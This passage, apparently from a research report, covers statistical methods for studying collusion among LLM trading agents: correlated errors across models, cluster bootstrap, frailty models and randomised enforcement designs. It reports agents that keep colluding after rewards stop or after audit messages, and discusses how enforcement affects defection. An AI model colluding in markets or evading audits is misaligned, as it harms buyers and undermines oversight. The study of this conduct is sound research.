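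*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make the same mistakes on questions with two possible answers. Across four small open models, errors correlated at 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. By the formula above, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies were worth hardly more.

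Part of the similarity comes from training. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the stage that teaches a model to favour preferred answers raised the correlation between errors from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. The questions were chosen to catch common misconceptions, so the errors may look more alike than they would on other questions.

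Using several vendors helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to this rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8.

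Models from different vendors can also be connected. On another leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. An analyst who grouped spells by vendor would have put these models' spells in separate groups.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to markets. The study gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's orders explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were more similar between more capable models, while sharing a provider made no detectable difference. The comparison used 21 pairs of models, but each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the result is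 less certain than its p-values suggest. With so few models, the study could also easily have missed an effect of the provider.

These studies all measure how similar the agents' answers or trades are, but agents that give similar answers need not collude for similar lengths of time. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings respond to the agents' choices. The agents' agreement was extreme on the first day, but how long it lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models.

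Cahyono's results allow a rough estimate of the correlation for collusion itself. After agents learned that the reward had stopped, 7 of 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs, 15 of 15 DeepSeek pairs and 14 of 15 Gemini pairs colluded in every remaining episode or all but one. An analysis of variance on these counts gives a correlation of about 0.4 between pairs that run the same model. After the audit message, the counts were 0, 12 and 12, which gives a correlation of about 0.6. Three models are far too few for a precise figure, but a ρ of 0.3 does not look too high.

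The effective sample size depends on the claim. It is almost 45 pairs for a claim about these three models, but only about seven for a claim about LLM agents in general, because the pairs fall into groups of 15 with a within-group correlation of 0.4.

### Resampling groups and modelling what they share

The cluster bootstrap is the simplest way to get realistic margins of error. The analyst draws whole groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, and keeps every spell in each group drawn. The analyst then recalculates the estimate, repeats the procedure several thousand times and takes the range covering the middle 95 per cent of the results. Cahyono did this with 4,000 resamples of his histories, keeping each history's runs together.

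The method needs many groups. An analyst who wanted to generalise beyond Cahyono's three models would have to resample models, and one resample in nine would contain the same model three times. His intervals avoid this problem because each describes only one model. Groups may also overlap, as when two pairs share a vendor but not a model. Resampling by the broadest grouping, here the vendor, is the cautious choice, although it leaves fewer groups to draw from.

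A shared frailty model estimates what the groups have in common. It gives each group j an unobserved multiplier uⱼ, so that spell i in that group has the hazard

hᵢⱼ(t) = uⱼ × h₀(t) × exp(βxᵢⱼ).

Each group has a multiplier u on the rate at which its spells end, so spells in a group with u = 2 end at twice the usual rate. The model estimates how much u varies between groups, and β is the effect estimated by comparing spells within the same group. If the same multiplier applies to both defection and enforcement, the model can also capture some dependence between causes, because groups with early defections also tend to have early enforcement. This is consistent with Tsiatis, whose result concerns a single ending per subject. Repeated spells add information only about dependence that the whole group shares.

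Frailty models require an assumed distribution for u, usually gamma, and several spells in most groups. They also assume that u is independent of the covariates. If collusion among one vendor's agents breaks down easily and the platform audits that vendor most, the model may overestimate how much audits shorten spells.

Neither method can fix a study that covers only one independent event. If one vendor updated one model and 30 arrangements ended that night, all 30 endings are evidence about a single update. The analyst needs data on other updates, preferably by other vendors, before generalizing about how updates affect collusion.

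### Randomising a cause

To learn how many members would defect without enforcement, a researcher can switch enforcement off in a random half of cases and compare the two halves. This requires no assumption about how enforcement and defection depend on each other. The result applies to conditions in which entry continues, so to learn about defection alone, the researcher would also have to block entrants.

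Suppose the share of collusion that ends by defection within three months rises from 25 to 40 per cent when enforcement stops. If spells are independent, a study needs about 150 with enforcement and 150 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this rise. If spells come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, and the researcher assigns whole groups to one condition or the other, the study needs about 330 per condition. Splitting each group between the two conditions lowers this to about 105, because the features its spells share then largely cancel out. Cahyono's comparisons within one saved history have the same advantage.

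Splitting a group works only if the treatment of one pair does not affect the others. Agents that share a memory or a vendor could learn from the unpoliced markets that enforcement has stopped. In that case the researcher has to assign whole groups to a treatment, which requires a larger sample. A more serious problem in a live market is that buyers keep paying high prices wherever the platform has switched enforcement off. Simulations and saved histories avoid this problem, though their results may not carry over to real markets.

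The researcher also has to decide what to tell the agents about enforcement. If they still expect it, the experiment removes the interventions but not the threat, and agents that would defect because of the threat will still do so. Telling a random half of the pairs without enforcement that it has stopped would show how much of the defection comes from the threat alone.
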